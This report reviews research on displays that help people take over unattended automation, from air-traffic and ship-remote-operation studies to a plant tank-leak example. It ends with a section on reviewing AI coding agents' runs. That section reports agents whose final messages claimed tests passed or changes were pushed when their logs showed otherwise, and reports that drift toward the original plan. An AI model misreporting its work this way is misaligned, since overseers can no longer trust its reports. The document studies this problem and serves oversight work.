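| **Replay with markers** | Red triangles on changed aircraft during the replay | Nearly 80% reported |
| **Markers on the live map** | Red triangles until the change was reported | Few changes missed, but more errors than any other display |
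| **CHEX** | A table linked to the map | All changes reported, with the fewest errors |

With the map alone, people took an average of 17 seconds to report a change that happened while they were watching and 23 seconds to report one that happened during an interruption. With CHEX, these averages fell to one second and ten seconds, respectively. The times exclude any period when the screen was blank. Telling people where something has changed is not enough. Participants could see from the markers on the live map which aircraft to look at, but they often had to guess what had happened to it.

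These results make CHEX look somewhat better than it is, because the software and the participants used the same definition of a significant change. The table was in effect a list of the correct answers. The experiment is strong evidence that people find changes much faster in a list than by searching for them. It does not show how people perform when the list omits the important change or includes it among many trivial ones, which is the main danger for an on-call analyst. If nobody had written a rule about pump speed, a change-history table would reveal no more about the leak than the message log did.

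### Replay

Replay plays back the recorded display, usually faster than real time. The viewer sees whatever an operator would have seen and has to spot the changes without help. In the experiment by St. John and colleagues, people using plain replay took 32 seconds to report a change that happened during an interruption, and they reported only half of these changes. When the researchers analysed obvious and less obvious changes separately, plain replay was slower than no aid, because people spent time watching it and still missed changes.

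Participants started a replay more than 30 times in each 15-minute scenario, and used it as often at the end of the experiment as at the beginning. People evidently cannot judge from experience whether such a display is helping them, which is a good reason not to choose a display by asking analysts which one they like. Cook and Smallman took this view in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (2013). They asked 27 experts on unmanned systems about their tasks and what they expected of future automation, but did not ask which display designs they preferred.

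Replay suits the tank analyst even less. At 20 times normal speed, the 162 minutes from the start of the leak to his login would take about eight of his 28 minutes, and he does not yet know where to start. For most of that time he would see the level at 80 per cent. The controllers who explained AutoPass's runs also watched replays, but an experimenter paused the replay at each important event.

*Selective replay* has the software do this job. It marks events on a timeline, and the viewer can select one to see the display as it was at that moment. Scott and colleagues tested this with their nine students, who had either the message history alone, a timeline with bookmarks, or a timeline that could also play an animation at about ten times normal speed. During a 35-minute session, the researchers called each student away six times, for about two minutes each time, to find places on an online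 map in another room. Students with either kind of timeline detected 90 per cent of the events they had missed, compared with 75 per cent for students with only the message history.

The evidence is weak because the groups averaged only three students each. Recovery times did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper reports a significant improvement in the accuracy of simple decisions, but the p-value was 0.102, just above the researchers' lenient threshold of 0.1. For complex decisions, students with bookmarks tended to recover faster than those with animation, probably because they did not have to watch the periods between events.

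Replay is most useful when the decision depends on how something changed. In one of the complex decisions, a dangerous area appeared across a drone's route while the student was away and then drifted south. The current map showed only that the drone had to go around it. A student who knew about the drift would know to send the drone around the north side. Selective replay can mislead by leaving out whatever happened between bookmarks. A viewer may also mistake an old screen for the live one, so the display must label past states clearly.

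### Timelines for supervisors of several drones

The same group then designed a simpler timeline for a mission commander, who oversees a team of drone operators protecting a convoy. The timeline's four rows show attacks on the convoy, lost drones, strikes scheduled too late to protect the convoy, and broken communication links. It covers the past ten minutes and the next five. For most kinds of event, selecting one shows more about it on the main map.

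Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008) ran the first test of the timeline in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*. They gave it to some of their 12 participants and interrupted everyone for a minute at a time. The timeline made no significant difference to recovery time or decision accuracy. Participants with military training took about 25 seconds longer to recover with it than without it. Only two people selected anything on it, according to the log files. Most participants compared the map with their memory of it from before the interruption, and sometimes also checked for messages that had arrived since.

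In *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, Sasangohar (2009) suspected that the test had been too easy, so he made the scenarios harder, lengthened the interruptions to two minutes and gave participants a more absorbing task during them. Each of the 24 participants completed one session with the timeline and one without it. With the timeline, they recovered in an average of 9.8 seconds, compared with 28.0 seconds without it, and made significantly better decisions, both simple and complex. *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014), a journal article, reports the same overall result.

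The two tests' results together suggest that a timeline becomes useful when people no longer remember enough of what happened. This is encouraging for on-call work, since the analyst has no memory of the run. But the tests differed in several ways, so the longer interruption may not be the only reason for the improvement.

A further test compared the separate timeline with one built into the main map. Fourteen people with some military training used both. Their recovery times and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, but most preferred the built-in version. Sasangohar had cut its history from ten minutes to two to make it fit, because earlier participants said they rarely used the older events. Those participants had been away for only two minutes, so they had little reason to look further back.

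### Summaries linked to the raw record

A summary condenses the run into a few statements or symbols, each with a link to the records behind it. The software applies rules to all the stored data to find what was abnormal, then groups related findings. For the tank, the analyst might read: "Pump speed rose from 01:10 with no increase in demand. Level steady until 03:40, now falling. Possible leak." Selecting the first sentence would open the graphs of pump speed and demand, starting shortly before 01:10.

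Smallman and Cook designed the Trendicon, a small symbol that summarizes a reading in an industrial plant. It can show that the reading is above normal, rising and getting worse, but has not yet reached its alarm limit. The user can open it to see the trend in detail. A Trendicon for the pump would have shown trouble well before 03:40. Their paper describes a prototype and reports no test of whether operators diagnose faults better with it.

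Without the link, an analyst short of time may not check the summary against the data, because they would have to search for the right graph. In the first CHEX experiment, people who had to match each row of a plain table to an aircraft on the map did less well than those whose table made the connection for them.

A summary can mislead more thoroughly than the other displays because it includes an interpretation. Like any briefing, it should give the evidence before the diagnosis and list any readings that do not fit it. Even then, a clear, confidently worded summary may discourage the analyst from opening the links.

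### What carries over to someone who never watched

Everyone in these experiments knew the situation before the interruption, and none was away for more than about two minutes at a time. St. John and Smallman divide recovery from an interruption into four stages, which help to show how much applies to an analyst:

- *Preparation* takes place before the interruption, for example by making notes.
- *Reorientation* is recalling what one was doing and why.
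- *Change detection* is finding out what is different.
- *Assimilation and response* is working out what the changes mean and what to do about them.

The analyst was not doing the task, so he misses the first two stages and reaches the third with no remembered picture to compare with the present one. This makes the case for automatic change detection even stronger. Without help, people who had watched the airspace until the screen went blank missed up to 48 per cent of the changes during interruptions, and someone who had never watched is unlikely to do better.

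*On the Nature of Interruptions in Complex Dynamic Tasks*, a study of simulated air traffic control, gives another reason to expect some of the findings to carry over. Mentally rehearsing the task was not an important factor in recovery, which suggests that much of the delay came from getting used to a changed scene. An analyst has to do that too. But the participants were students with limited training, and they had all seen the scene before it changed.

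The experiment on dynamic positioning resembles on-call work more closely, because an alarm signaled when participants should act. The 22 novices monitored nine readings, with and without software that highlighted significant changes. Van der Kleij and colleagues found that the software helped them recover awareness after an interruption but increased their workload when there had been no interruption. A change-history display may therefore be more useful to an on-call analyst than to an operator who has been paying attention.

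The recovery times do not apply to on-call analysts. Ten seconds was enough for people who already knew the mission, the display and what the situation had been two minutes earlier. Like the shuttle controllers in their handovers, they could understand a change as soon as they heard of it. An analyst needs to know the starting point as well as the change, and will spend most of the time on the fourth stage, which these experiments tested only with brief decisions.

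An analyst who has just logged in also has less reason to avoid clutter. CHEX keeps its table at the side so that it does not distract people from watching the map, but the analyst has no such task to protect yet. St. John and Smallman suggest that people returning from an interruption may benefit from seeing changes on the main display, even if this adds some clutter. In their test of a mission-supervision task, showing new messages there worked better than making people select them. An analyst's display could open with the history in the main view and move it to the side once he has taken control.

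### Requirements for showing the past

The display should show the events that bear on decisions the analyst may have to make. Scott and colleagues found that students relied on bookmarks for threats and targets, which affected their next action, and complained that other bookmarks cluttered the timeline. For the tank, the relevant events include changes in level, demand and pump speed, manual commands, and expected events that did not occur. As Dekker and Woods's advice implies, the rules for selecting events must also cover how hard the automation is working, or the display will not reveal the leak. No set of rules will cover every fault, and Smallman and Cook warn that watching a few indicators can delay detection if they are the wrong ones. So the analyst needs to be able to change the selection and search the full record.

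The time scale should depend on when the trouble began, not on when the alarm sounded. If the tank analyst opened a ten-minute history, like the one on the mission commander's timeline, at 03:52, it would start at 03:42. He would see a pump at full speed and a falling level, but not how they came about. A better display would go back far enough to include part of the last period when all the relevant readings were normal, for comparison. It should also let him zoom in to seconds to separate alarms that look simultaneous on a graph of the whole night.

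Analysts can tell whether a reading is unusual by comparing it with normal runs. The display could draw tonight's pump speed over the range from previous nights with similar demand. An average alone would not be enough, since a speed of 72 per cent might be normal only on some nights. Engineers should choose reference nights that they know were healthy. If a small leak had been growing for weeks, recent nights would contain the same fault, and tonight might look only slightly abnormal. Engineers should also update the reference nights when the equipment or its settings change.

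Finally, the display must mark gaps in the record. Suppose the pump's speed sensor stopped reporting at 01:00 and came back at 03:30. If the software joined the readings on either side of the gap with a straight line, the display would show a steady rise that was never recorded. If it repeated the last reading instead, the speed would appear normal until a sudden jump at 03:30, and the analyst would look for something that broke then. A shaded gap labelled "no data, 01:00 to 03:30" would avoid both mistakes. The label should also distinguish lost data from data that the analyst lacks permission to see, as on Heinrich Hertz, because a colleague in the control room may be able to read him the restricted values over the phone.

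## Showing the present state, the automation's aims and the time left

A history of the night can show the tank analyst that something changed at 01:10, but he still has to decide what to do. When he opens the display at 03:52, the level is 68 per cent, so it will reach its limit in 38 minutes, at 04:30. He therefore has until 04:20 to choose the ten-minute remedy. Before he acts, he needs answers to five questions.

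| Question | Answer at 03:52 | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| **What state is the system in?** | Level 68% and falling, pump at maximum speed | He attends to the pump alarm and overlooks the tank |
| **What is the automation trying to do?** | Hold the level at 80% | He thinks the pump is racing because of a fault, and slows it |
| **What will it do next if left alone?** | Keep the pump at full speed, since it has no other response | He waits for the controller to recover the level |
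| **Which actions are still open?** | Reduce demand, start the spare pump, shut the plant down | He begins a ten-minute remedy with five minutes left |
| **Which cannot be undone?** | Shutting down, if a restart takes a day | He loses a day's production to a fault he could have contained |

Automation that protects one piece of equipment can endanger the rest of the system, and people can't prevent this unless they know what the automation is about to do. In March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky was crossing an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast in a storm when the automation shut down her engines because of low lubricating-oil pressure. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) recounts that 18 low-oil alarms had sounded between five and nine that morning, each clearing within seconds. The crew presumably did not realise that such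 warnings could lead to a shutdown. The ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restarted the engines.

Sheltered water was only half an hour away, so Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to defer the shutdown, even at the risk of damaging the engines. He was working from an interim accident report and had to guess what the designers and crew were thinking. Still, nobody could tell from the words "low oil pressure" that the engines were about to stop. A message such as "Engines will stop if pressure stays low" would have made the decision obvious.

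### A display for getting into the loop quickly

Thomas Porathe, a design researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, helped to plan a shore centre for unmanned ships in MUNIN, a European project that ran from 2012 to 2015. Each operator would look after about six ships on the open sea, spending ten minutes of every hour on each and leaving it unobserved for the other 50. In *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, Porathe (2022) asks how a display can help an operator who comes to the console in response to an alarm and does not know what is going on. An on-call analyst is in the same position, except that the operator is already on duty.

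His answer is the "quickly getting into the loop" display, a screen that opens by itself when the automation asks for help. It has a fixed layout, so that operators can learn in training where to find each item:

- A *classification icon* at the top left shows the kind of problem, such as a mechanical failure or a ship coming too close. For an approaching ship, it gives the type, the size and the side of the ship that someone on the bridge would see.
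- A *countdown*, drawn as a shrinking pie chart with a number, gives the time until the automation carries out its plan.
- A *conditions symbol* combines daylight, visibility, wind and current.
- A *written problem statement* describes what has happened, cites the rule or checklist that applies, and says what the automation is preparing to do. The operator can also order the action at once.
- A *map or camera view* shows the situation, or a diagram of the machinery if the fault is mechanical.

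The border is yellow for information, orange for a warning and red for an alarm. In Porathe's example, it is orange. Another ship approaching from port should give way but shows no sign of doing so. The collision regulations require the operator's ship to keep its course and speed at first, but allow it to manoeuvre once the other ship is clearly failing to act. The countdown shows that the automation will manoeuvre in 36 seconds.

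An earlier paper, Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), sets out three aims for the display: to show the situation at a glance, to show how the automation interprets the situation and what it plans to do, and to give the operator simple ways to overrule the automation. The paper illustrates the last two with a control panel proposed for a small passenger ferry. A solid green line shows the turn the automation has chosen, dashed green lines show other turns that the regulations allow, and yellow and red lines show turns that break them. The operator overrules the automation by clicking on another line.

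Porathe also wants the automation to always have a plan and to carry it out if nobody responds. A lost radio link or a slow operator would then not leave the ship without control. He accepts that this will never be fully possible, because no software will be able to handle some situations. The tank is now in such a situation, because its controller can only pump and the pump is already at full speed.

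The display is an early concept. The 2021 paper was desk research because the pandemic prevented interviews with users. The 2022 paper describes a first sketch as work in progress, with tests planned, and the 2023 paper presents the same sketch with further guidelines. None of the three papers reports a trial with operators, so the display is useful as a list of what to show, but there is no evidence yet of how quickly or accurately people can use it.

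An on-call version would need to show the night's timeline beside Porathe's screen, which covers only the present and the next few minutes. That may be enough for a ship on a collision course, but it would not show that the tank's trouble began at 01:10. Porathe's countdown runs to the moment when the automation acts, but the tank controller has no further action to take. The analyst instead needs to see that the level will reach its limit at 04:30 and that he must choose the ten-minute remedy by 04:20. A single unlabelled countdown could lead him to think he has ten minutes more than he does.

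The automation also has to diagnose the problem correctly before it can select the right information. Porathe acknowledges that after a wrong diagnosis the display will show irrelevant information and the operator will lose time. If the automation doesn't detect a problem, no display will open. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) distinguishes four cases for remote ship operators: they approve the system's proposal, reject it, receive an alert without a proposal, or detect the problem themselves. Porathe's layout suits the first two cases best. The tank analyst has received an alert without a proposal, so most of his screen should help him work out his own answer.

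### How long people take to take over

Porathe says the time an operator needs to get into the loop, whether six seconds or six minutes, depends on how complex the situation is and what the operator was doing before. A watch officer who has followed an encounter from the start may need only seconds, while one who has been busy with another ship will probably need minutes. He suggests scheduling operators at different *readiness levels*, so that the automation has an expected response time and can request help early enough.

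Experiments with remote operators have mostly tested the shorter end of this range. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control* (Veitch and colleagues, 2024), 32 people supervised automated ships. In one task, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, and in the other, participants had to notice the event and take over themselves. They performed worse when they supervised three ships, had little time or had no decision support. Longer monitoring made them more bored but had only a minor effect on performance. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) gives the time limits as 20 and 60 seconds. It also cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which people could be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simple scenarios.

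These participants had been monitoring the ships, so their times are close to a minimum for an on-call analyst. Ships' captains are a better comparison because they are often off the bridge when a junior officer calls for help. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), surveyed 47 master mariners about such calls. The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. In the most stressful call they could remember, they took 3.1 of the 8.1 minutes available, which left five minutes to act.

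Some estimates were much longer than the average, and the longest for an emergency was ten minutes. A captain who took that long would have missed the deadline in an average stressful call. More experienced captains did not report shorter times, so a designer can't rely on experience to make up for a poor display.

In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains considered the officer's briefing effective. Only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages, and 11 considered those ineffective. The sample was small, and the captains were recalling events sometimes perhaps from years before. The result is still discouraging for on-call work, because the tank analyst has only the alarms and messages. With no officer to ask, three minutes is an optimistic estimate.

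One response is to give the person more time. *Foundation models on the bridge* proposes that, between the alert and the operator's decision, the software make one cautious manoeuvre and briefly give its reason, or make no manoeuvre if it finds none suitable. The operator can override it immediately. At the tank, the equivalent would be to reduce demand automatically as soon as the pump reached its maximum speed. This would slow the fall in level while the analyst was still logging in, but the display would have to show clearly that the automation had reduced demand, so that he did not mistake the reduction for another symptom.

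### What transparency does for accuracy, speed and workload

Showing the automation's actions, reasons and next step takes space on the screen and time to read. Controlled studies fairly consistently find that people make better decisions with this information, but results differ on whether they also decide faster.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret an automatic collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. Navigators had better situation awareness with the more transparent versions, and their workload did not rise. But they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its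 reasoning. Complex traffic reduced navigators' comprehension, but transparency made up for the loss. The extra reading time therefore helped most where the situation was hardest to understand, though the researchers warn against applying transparency carelessly to urgent tasks.

Two other experiments found no such delay. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people with a highly transparent display judged more accurately when to use the automation's advice, reached correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports the same three benefits for high over medium transparency. It suggests that people were faster because the display used icons and graphics instead of the text used in earlier studies. The experiment did not compare the two formats, so this is a plausible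 guess. Still, it is a reason to draw the tank's predicted level as a line running down to the limit rather than describe it in a sentence.

In the second of these experiments, people accepted good advice more often with the more transparent display, but were no better at rejecting bad advice. This is a problem for on-call work because an organisation calls an analyst when its automation has met something it can't handle, so he is likely to see bad advice more often than a person who watches normal operation. However, a review of the research, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes studies in which people with more transparent displays also rejected more wrong proposals. Transparency can evidently help people reject bad advice, but a team can't assume that its own display does.

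Most of these participants worked on short, simulated tasks. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* is closer to industrial practice, because it tested licensed nuclear crews in full-scope simulators. In its first two experiments, crews appeared to benefit from displays that showed the activity of local automation, such as interlocks and controllers. A tank-level controller is automation of this kind. The conclusion does not extend to the third experiment, in which automation took over whole procedures and had separate displays.

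Training can explain some of the automation's behaviour before the analyst is called. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect decision aid for avoiding collisions. Those whose instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used followed its advice more often and performed better. If the tank analyst has learnt in training that the controller reads only the level and adjusts only the pump, the display need not explain this during a call, and he will also know that the controller cannot detect a leak.

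More information can also make awareness worse. Mutzenich (2022) studied people who, like an on-call analyst, had to understand a situation from scratch, in their case a remote vehicle's surroundings seen on video. They did worse when the display included a rear-view feed. The tank display should therefore open with the few readings relevant to the decision and leave the rest one click away.

### The Idaho experiment

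*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment at Idaho National Laboratory with a task much like the tank's. Sixteen employees, four of whom had worked as process operators, ran a simulated chemical plant that heated water, mixed it with a chemical and supplied two customers. They had to keep seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within range. Poor training had been a problem in an earlier experiment with 101 students, so this time each participant had to run the plant for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before the tests began. Each participant spent about ten hours on the study.

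Each participant worked at four levels of automation. Under *manual* control, the participant did everything. With *intermediate* automation, the software warned when a reading was about to leave its range, proposed a solution, estimated the time remaining, and offered buttons to confirm or disregard the proposal. With *adaptable* automation, the participant chose which parts of the plant to hand to the software. With *automatic* control, the software ran everything and the participant watched.

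In each 20-minute run, customers changed their orders twice and a pump failed twice. Some pumps lost flow without explicit warning. The researchers measured how long at least one reading was out of range in the minute after each fault and in the minute after production restarted following each order change.

| Level of automation | Seconds out of range after a changed order | Seconds out of range after a fault | Safety shutdowns per fault |
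|---|---|---|---|
| **Manual** | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| **Intermediate** | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| **Adaptable** | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| **Automatic** | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

More automation improved performance with the changed orders and worsened it after the faults, a result known as the lumberjack pattern. Le Blanc and colleagues attribute part of this to poorer situation awareness, but their evidence for that is thin. When the simulation froze and participants answered questions about the previous three minutes, they scored 5.81 out of 6 under manual control and 5.73 under automatic control. The faults also took more work to handle under automatic control. A participant who already had a pump in manual only had to adjust its flow, whereas one whose pump was in automatic had to notice the fault, take the pump out of automatic and then adjust it. That extra step may explain some of the eleven-second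 difference between the best and worst results.

The intermediate condition is the most interesting one for the design of an on-call display. Its prompt contained a proposed action, a time limit and a choice, much like Porathe's display, and participants who had it recovered from faults almost as well as those in manual control. But the experiment changed both the prompt and how much the software did, so it can't show that the prompt was responsible. The participants had also been watching the plant, and with practice their time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. An analyst who sees a prompt a few times a year would get much less practice.

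If the tank analyst has to put the pump controller into manual before he can change anything, the display should also show which mode the controller is in and how to switch it. Otherwise, he might set a new pump speed and not notice the controller setting it back.

### The risk of a ready-made diagnosis

If the display opened with "Tank 3 is leaking", it would be right on this night and could save the analyst several minutes. But the same readings could come from a worn pump or from a meter that understates how much liquid the plant is drawing. If the pump were worn, the analyst might spend his 28 minutes looking for a leak instead of starting the spare pump. He has not watched the run, so he cannot check the diagnosis against his own memory of it.

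Taking longer to check has drawbacks, but so does hurrying. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* compared people who searched X-ray images under low and high time pressure. Accuracy fell from 90.4 to 83.7 per cent under high pressure, mainly because people missed more of the items they were looking for. An automated aid did not compensate, as people were slightly less accurate with it (86.3 per cent) than without it (88.3 per cent). Searching a bag is much simpler than diagnosing a plant, so these figures do not apply directly to analysts, but an analyst in a hurry may well make the same type of error by missing the reading that contradicts the diagnosis.

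#### Evidence first

Designers can put the evidence at the top of the screen and the diagnosis below it or behind a button. Analysts then form their own view before they see the diagnosis, and keep the newcomer's advantage that incoming shuttle controllers had when they questioned an outgoing colleague. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) found that explanations describing the situation had a more positive effect than those prescribing what to do. This favours showing evidence, but the study did not test which should come first.

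In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies of transparency had usually combined the extra information with a recommendation. The information may have improved participants' decisions despite the recommendation, or the two may have improved them together. Gegoff and colleagues also suspect that a recommendation encourages automation bias, and suggest that people might do better with the information alone.

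Evidence takes time to read, so this method suits the tank better than Porathe's approaching ship. The analyst has 28 minutes and can spend two or three of them looking at the level, the pump speed and the flows before he opens the diagnosis. An operator with 36 seconds has to start from the proposed action and check whatever could make it dangerous.

#### Rival explanations

A display can also set the automation's answer beside an alternative. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built such a display for ships. Their software gives each possible manoeuvre a cost for collision risk, a cost for breaking the regulations, a cost for leaving the planned course, and so on, then proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the proposal, it compares it with the original route and with one other manoeuvre. For each comparison, it picks the single cost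 on which the proposal improves most. With invented numbers, one comparison might look like this:

| Cost | Proposed turn | Original route | Advantage of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collision risk** | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| **Breaking the regulations** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Leaving the planned course** | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| **Total** | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The display would explain that the turn keeps the ships further apart. This explanation is short enough to read in an emergency, but it is one-sided because the method includes only the criteria on which the proposal scores better. The map shows the longer route, but the explanation would never list it as a drawback.

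Four experienced deck officers tried the display in four simulated encounters and rated it useful, especially the alternative manoeuvre. They were less sure that it gave them enough information to decide, and their answers suggest that it added to their workload. One ignored the explanation in a simple encounter because the plotted course was clear enough, and another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. In an encounter with two oncoming ships, three officers declined the proposal because they wanted to contact the other vessels and choose an alternative manoeuvre that breaks one of the collision regulations. The display could show them such a manoeuvre, but the software could not communicate with the other ships.

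The officers could pause and rewind the video, and the researchers did not measure speed or correctness, so the study shows only what four people thought of the display. The alternatives it presented were also manoeuvres, not causes. A diagnostic display using the same method might answer "Why a leak and not a worn pump?" with "The pump's measured delivery matches its speed." To avoid the one-sidedness, the display should add the best evidence for the rival cause, or say that there is none. It should also leave room for a cause that is not on the list.

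#### Confidence

Porathe's ferry panel shows a certainty of 98 for its chosen turn. Such a number takes almost no time to read, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that telling people whether the automation was somewhat or highly confident did not improve their accuracy. The experiment tested only two levels of confidence, and presenting confidence differently might help.

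The software's confidence may also be least reliable for the unfamiliar faults that bring in an on-call analyst, because it is calculated from known faults. "Leak likely, but the flow meter was last tested in March" gives the analyst a reading to check against another instrument, which "Leak, 85%" does not. A team that does show a number should first compare the software's past estimates with the faults actually found.

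No experiment described here compares all three approaches with a ready-made diagnosis, and none tests people called to a run they had not observed. From what is known so far, the safest design for the tank shows the evidence first, then two or three possible causes with the readings for and against each. The display can best express its confidence in a cause by giving a reason to doubt it.

### The tank display at 03:52

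The top of the screen could read: "Level 68%, falling 1 point a minute. Limit 30% at about 04:30. Choose an action by 04:20." A graph below it would extend the falling level as a line to the limit. The next line of text would give the controller's aim and what it can do next: "Controller trying to hold 80%. Pump already at maximum, no further response available."

This forecast holds only if the level keeps falling at the same rate, but the leak has been growing all night. If the rate rose at once to one and a half points a minute, the level would reach the limit in about 25 minutes, at 04:17. The analyst would then have until 04:07 to choose the ten-minute remedy, which is 15 minutes instead of 28. Showing only 04:30 would hide this risk, so the display should show a range of times and base the warning on the earliest.

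The display should then show what each action would do under each possible cause. The table below lists the causes that fit the night's readings, and the spare pump is the ten-minute remedy.

| Action | If the tank is leaking | If the pump is worn | If the meter reads too low | Can he undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reduce demand** | Slows the fall | Slows the fall | Slows the fall | Yes, by restoring demand |
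| **Start the spare pump** | May hold the level, but feeds the leak | Restores the supply | May hold the level | He can stop the pump, but not recover spilt liquid |
| **Shut the plant down** | Stops the plant's draw, but not the leak | Lets the level recover | Lets the level recover | Not tonight, as a restart takes a day |

The table shows the analyst that reducing demand helps whatever the cause and can be reversed, so he can do it before he finishes the diagnosis. As calculated earlier, halving the rate of fall at 04:00 would move the limit from 04:30 to 05:00. He could use some of that extra time to check a camera for spilt liquid, or to compare the pump's delivery with its speed, before deciding whether to start the spare. A display that separates actions that are safe now from those that depend on the right diagnosis reduces the conflict between speed and accuracy.

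The display should require more care when the analyst cannot undo an action. It could show which cause would justify the action, which reading would confirm that cause, and how long the option will remain open. An "Are you sure?" box would add a click without helping him decide. The analyst must still be able to shut down quickly when the level is close to its limit, so the information should sit beside the button without blocking it.

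The analyst may also lose his connection or fail to decide in time. Porathe's rule is that the automation should always have a plan, so the engineers could program the plant to reduce demand by itself at 04:10 if nobody had acted. The display would show this plan from the start, with a countdown and buttons to bring the reduction forward, postpone it or cancel it.

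## Reviewing the runs of AI agents

An *AI agent* is a program built on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, and it chooses its own steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The work can take hours, so people often leave an agent running and come back to judge the result. Like the tank analyst, they then have to understand a run that nobody watched.

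Suppose the engineers at the tank plant want a new alarm that sounds when the feed pump runs unusually fast. At six in the evening, one of them gives the job to a *coding agent*, which writes and runs software. She then goes home, and in the morning she finds a message from the agent: "Added the pump-speed alarm and updated the settings. All tests pass." She has to decide whether to install the new software in a plant that has no staff at night. If the agent had paged her at midnight to ask whether it could overwrite the old settings, she would have been on call for a live run and had less time to read much the same record.

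### A record partly written by the automation

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) divides a coding agent's record into three parts. The *stated plan* is what the agent writes about its intentions. The *log* lists its *tool calls*, such as each file it read or changed and each command it ran. The *self-report* is its final message to the user. The surrounding software stores the log automatically, but the agent composes the plan and the self-report. An engineer chose the wording of the pump alarm at the tank and the condition that triggers it. A language model composed "All tests pass" that night, and no engineer had specified its wording or the condition for displaying it.

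Two researchers analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, with a median of 59 per session. Only 1,148 calls, about one in 310, matched a pattern for commands that cannot be undone, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Reviewers most need to see these calls, but a chronological list makes them hard to find among the file reads and searches.

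The record also contains a lot of prose. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that a person overseeing an agent has to follow its written reasoning, its changing plans and its exchanges with other software. The reasoning reads like an explanation, but they cite research in which such reasoning did not reflect what drove the agent's actions. (Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, is not the Mitchell who described the satellite studies.)

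Several agents may share one job, with a coordinating agent assigning tasks. A failure can then occur because one agent did not pass on information that another needed. For example, one agent might find that the plant stores pump speed as a percentage, while another writes the alarm limit in revolutions per minute. Each agent's log would look sensible by itself, and neither would show that a message was missing. A timeline with one row per agent and a line for each message would make such a gap easier to notice.

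One early mistake can also cause several visible defects. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a single planning error leads to four. A reviewer who treats the defects separately may repair all four and leave the cause in place. To tell a cause from a symptom, Jarmak suggests asking whether the later defects would have occurred if the earlier step had gone differently.

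Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026, *HERA*) built a laboratory agent called HERA to measure quantum devices at very low temperatures, and they keep a thorough record of each session. The record contains the agent's instructions, data sheets for the device and the instruments, the raw measurements, the agent's notes on problems, and a transcript of every action and message. The agent works in two notebooks, one for measurement and one for analysis, and writes its reasons beside the code. The laboratory's researchers document their own experiments in the same way, so they can read the agent's session as they would a colleague's.

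### How far to trust the agent's own account

In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the agent's self-report mentioned about 9 per cent of its actions. They also gave each self-report to a language model and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They scored each list against the log on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.20.

Both figures mostly show that the reports were short. The median report made four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a typical report could cover no more than four of 59 actions, or 7 per cent. On their scale, even an accurate list of four actions out of 59 would score about 0.13. A short report is useful if it covers the right four actions, but neither figure measures whether it does.

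Their other main finding is more worrying. They tested whether a report resembles the agent's plan more than its actions, after sorting the steps in all three records into types such as reading, writing and running. Here is a simple invented case:

| Record | Steps |
|---|---|
| **Stated plan** | Read, write, run tests |
| **Log** | Read, write, read, write |
| **Self-report** | Read, wrote, ran tests |

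All three steps in the report appear in the plan in the same order, but only two of them appear in the log. The researchers subtract the share of steps found in the log from the share found in the plan, which gives 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive result means that the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

The median result was zero, so reports were not generally biased towards the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled that plan. The calculation may produce part of this relationship, because both measures use the same plan and log, although adjusting for the lengths of the records hardly changed the result. If the relationship holds, self-reports are least reliable when something unexpected has happened, which is when reviewers most need them.

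One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed only searches through the test files. Another claimed to have sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no such command. The researchers hand-checked 99 claims drawn from those that simple matching rules could not settle, and found support in the log for 36. Because of that selection, the result is not an error rate for agents in general. A language model judging the same claims accepted about two-thirds of them, so a team that uses one model to check another's report may let many false claims through.

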